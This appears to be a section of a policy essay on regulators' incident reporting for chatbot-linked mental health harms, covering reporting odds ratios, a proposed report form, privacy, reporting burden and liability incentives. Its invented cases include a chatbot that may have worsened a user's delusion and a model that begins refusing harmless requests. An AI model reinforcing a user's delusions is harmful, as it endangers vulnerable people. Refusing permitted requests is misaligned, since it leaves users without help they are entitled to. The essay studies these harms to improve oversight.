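Once reports arrive, analysts can look for a model that people connect with delusions unusually often. Suppose a regulator has received 400 reports about Model X and 2,000 about all other models:

| | Reports of delusions | Reports of other problems | Total |
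|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| All other models | 60 | 1,940 | 2,000 |

The *reporting odds ratio* compares the odds that a report concerns delusions for Model X with the same odds for its competitors:

reporting odds ratio = (40 / 360) / (60 / 1,940) ≈ 3.6

A value of 1 would mean that delusions made up the same share of reports in both groups. The 95% confidence interval is about 2.4 to 5.4, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. In drug safety, a result like this gives analysts a reason to read the individual cases and look for other evidence. It doesn't mean that Model X causes 3.6 times as many delusions.

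Publicity could produce the same ratio. If Model X had the same mix of reports as its competitors, it would have about 11 delusion reports alongside its 360 others. Suppose a widely covered lawsuit then prompts relatives to check phones for conversations with Model X, making them 3.6 times as likely to report a delusion. The 11 reports become 40 and the ratio rises from 1 to 3.6, even though Model X is no more dangerous than before. Analysts could check for this by comparing reports before and after the news broke, or by looking at hospital admissions, which depend less on what relatives have read.

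Publicity about refusals could have the opposite effect. If Model X began to refuse harmless requests and 1,000 annoyed users reported it, the number of reports of other problems would rise from 360 to 1,360. The reporting odds ratio would fall to 0.95, and the delusion signal would disappear even though no delusions had been prevented. A regulator could avoid this by leaving complaints about refusals out of the comparison, but it should still keep them, because a refusal can itself harm someone in distress.

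The ratio also doesn't account for how many people use each model. If Model X had 100 million users and its competitors had 150 million in total, there would be 0.4 delusion reports per million users for Model X and for its competitors. The ratio would still be 3.6, because users of Model X reported fewer other kinds of problems. Reports per million users are therefore worth publishing too, but they aren't rates of harm either. Delusions could be twice as common among Model X's users as among its competitors' users, yet produce the same number of reports per million users, if Model X's users were half as likely to report them.

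### A usable report

A form for severe mental health harm should let investigators compare cases and, eventually, work out what made some conversations dangerous. This is what it could contain, with invented details for the man with the licence plates:

| Field | What to record | The man's report |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Product, version and dates, and whether the person used an app, a website or another company's software | The company's app, with the version for each of the five weeks |
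| Conversation length | Messages, hours and days, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations | 2,900 messages on 28 evenings, with memory switched on |
| Prior vulnerability | Earlier illness, drug use, lost sleep or recent stress, with separate answers for "none" and "unknown" | Depression six years earlier, no known psychosis |
| Outcome | The worst harm, when it happened and how the person is now | 12 days in hospital, back at work after four months |
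| Transcript | Complete, partial or missing, and who consented | Complete, with his consent after he recovered |
| Causal confidence | Separate judgments on whether the chatbot started the illness and whether it made it worse, with reasons | Possibly started it, probably made it worse |
| Users exposed | How many people used the same version, and for how long | 40 million people over the five weeks |

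An incident report has to record the exact model version, not just the product's name, because a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same, as GPT-5's did in 2025. The company can look up which version answered each message, so it should add the version even when somebody else sends the original report.

Recording conversation length in incident reports could help test rules as well as models. From July 2027, SB 1119's default settings will limit children to one hour in a single session and two hours a day. The reports could show whether severe harms mostly follow much longer use, and so whether these limits address the right problem. But investigators couldn't tell whether length itself was dangerous unless they also knew how many users have equally long conversations and come to no harm.

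Clinicians and families are better placed than companies to describe a person's prior vulnerability. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) points out that past suicide attempts and self-harm are the most reliable indicators of future suicide risk, but most AI systems have no access to this history. Recording a vulnerability should not excuse the chatbot. A doctor records a patient's allergy to help explain a reaction and protect the next patient, and a chatbot company could use information about earlier psychosis in the same way.

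Incident reports need a separate field for the outcome because even people at high risk often survive. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who said that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four would die by suicide within the next couple of years. A report that recorded only a dangerous conversation would not show whether any harm followed. For suicidal thoughts and behaviour, reporters could use the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which clinicians already use to describe the severity of risk consistently.

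Incident reports could record confidence that the model caused the harm on a scale like the one used in drug safety, which runs from "certain" through "probable" and "possible" to "unlikely", with separate categories for cases that lack enough information. Drug safety assessors ask whether the drug came before the symptoms, whether something else could explain them, whether the patient improved after stopping the drug and whether the symptoms returned if the patient took it again.

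These questions work less well for chatbots. The man recovered after he stopped using the chatbot, but he also started medication and slept properly in hospital. Nobody could ethically return him to the chatbot to see if his delusion came back. The transcript can partly make up for this. If he was already certain about the licence plates before his first message, the chatbot didn't start that belief. If the chatbot was the first to suggest that his employer was involved, it probably made the delusion worse.

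Nobody could fill in the whole form alone. The sister could describe how he had changed, the hospital could supply the diagnosis and outcome, and the company could supply the version, the length of the conversations and the number of users exposed. Each could complete a short form under a shared case number, which would also stop the regulator from counting one person three times. A report with some fields missing would still be useful if those fields were marked as unknown.

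### Privacy and workload

The transcript is the most valuable part of the report and the most intrusive. The man can consent to sharing what he wrote about himself, but his messages also accuse his sister and employer, who may not want strangers to read the accusations. Even without names, details such as an age, a town and the date of an arrest can identify someone, so public versions should group ages and leave out exact dates.

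The form should accept cases even when the person harmed has died or refuses to share the conversation. A clinician or relative could summarise how the chatbot responded, and the report could note that nobody had checked the summary against the original conversation. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, one point the industry has yet to agree on is how to protect users' privacy while reporting on safety measurements.

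The burden of reporting depends mostly on what triggers a report. OpenAI estimates that 560,000 users a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the company had to report every case, and each report took half an hour, it would need 7,000 full-time staff to write them. Most reports would concern people whom ChatGPT hadn't harmed, and the regulator would have little chance of finding the ones that involved real harm.

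A rule based on outcomes would be much easier to follow. It could require companies to report any death, psychiatric hospital admission or serious self-harm that they learn of and that followed heavy use of their chatbot, without having to decide whether the chatbot was to blame. In the earlier invented example, Model B contributed to 36,500 severe harms a year among 100 million users. Even if the company found every one and spent two hours on each report, it would need about 35 full-time staff. Near misses could be reported voluntarily, and distress signals could be measured from periodic samples of conversations.

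### Liability and honest reporters

A company may worry that its report will help someone sue it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that SB 243 lets individuals seek damages of at least $1,000, and a wrongful death claim could cost a company far more. Saltz and Leibowicz found that legal sensitivity and competition already limit what AI companies share with one another about suicide prevention.

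Suppose reporting an episode makes a $5 million payout 10 percentage points more likely, which adds $500,000 to the company's expected costs. If the fine for hiding it is $1 million, the maximum under SB 53, and regulators catch one hidden case in five, the expected fine is $200,000. The company would save an average of $300,000 by staying silent. A higher fine, a better chance of detection or some legal protection for reports could make reporting less expensive than silence.

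Aviation offers a model for legally protecting people who report incidents. American pilots can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the Federal Aviation Administration waives some penalties for people who promptly report unintentional violations. A chatbot law could similarly prevent anyone from using a report as an admission of fault. It should still let families obtain the conversations, or the protection would make it harder for them to find out what happened. New York's frontier law already allows large developers to argue that another person or factor was responsible for an incident.

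Legal protection wouldn't stop the public from punishing companies for honest reporting. Suppose Companies C and D have chatbots with the same number of users. C's chatbot contributes to 100 severe harms a year, and C looks hard enough to find and report 50. D's chatbot contributes to 200, but D reports only 10. A newspaper that compared the reports would call C's chatbot five times as dangerous as D's, although it contributes to half as many severe harms.

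A second source of reports can expose the difference. If a company and a group of clinicians find cases independently, the total is roughly:

total cases ≈ company reports × clinician reports / cases that appear in both

Suppose clinicians report 40 of C's cases, and 20 of these match the company's own 50 reports. The estimated total is 50 × 40 / 20 = 100, so C reported about half its cases. If clinicians report 80 of D's cases and four match D's own 10 reports, the estimated total is 10 × 80 / 4 = 200, so D reported about 5%. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many animals live in an area from two rounds of trapping.

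With only four matches, the estimate for D is very uncertain, since two more would reduce it to 133. The method also assumes that the company is no more likely to know about a case if the clinicians know about it. This is often untrue, because both will probably hear about a death that reaches the news. Such cases increase the overlap and make the estimated total too low. But publishing even a rough estimate next to each company's count would help readers see that D's ten reports may reflect how little it looked for cases more than how safe its chatbot is.
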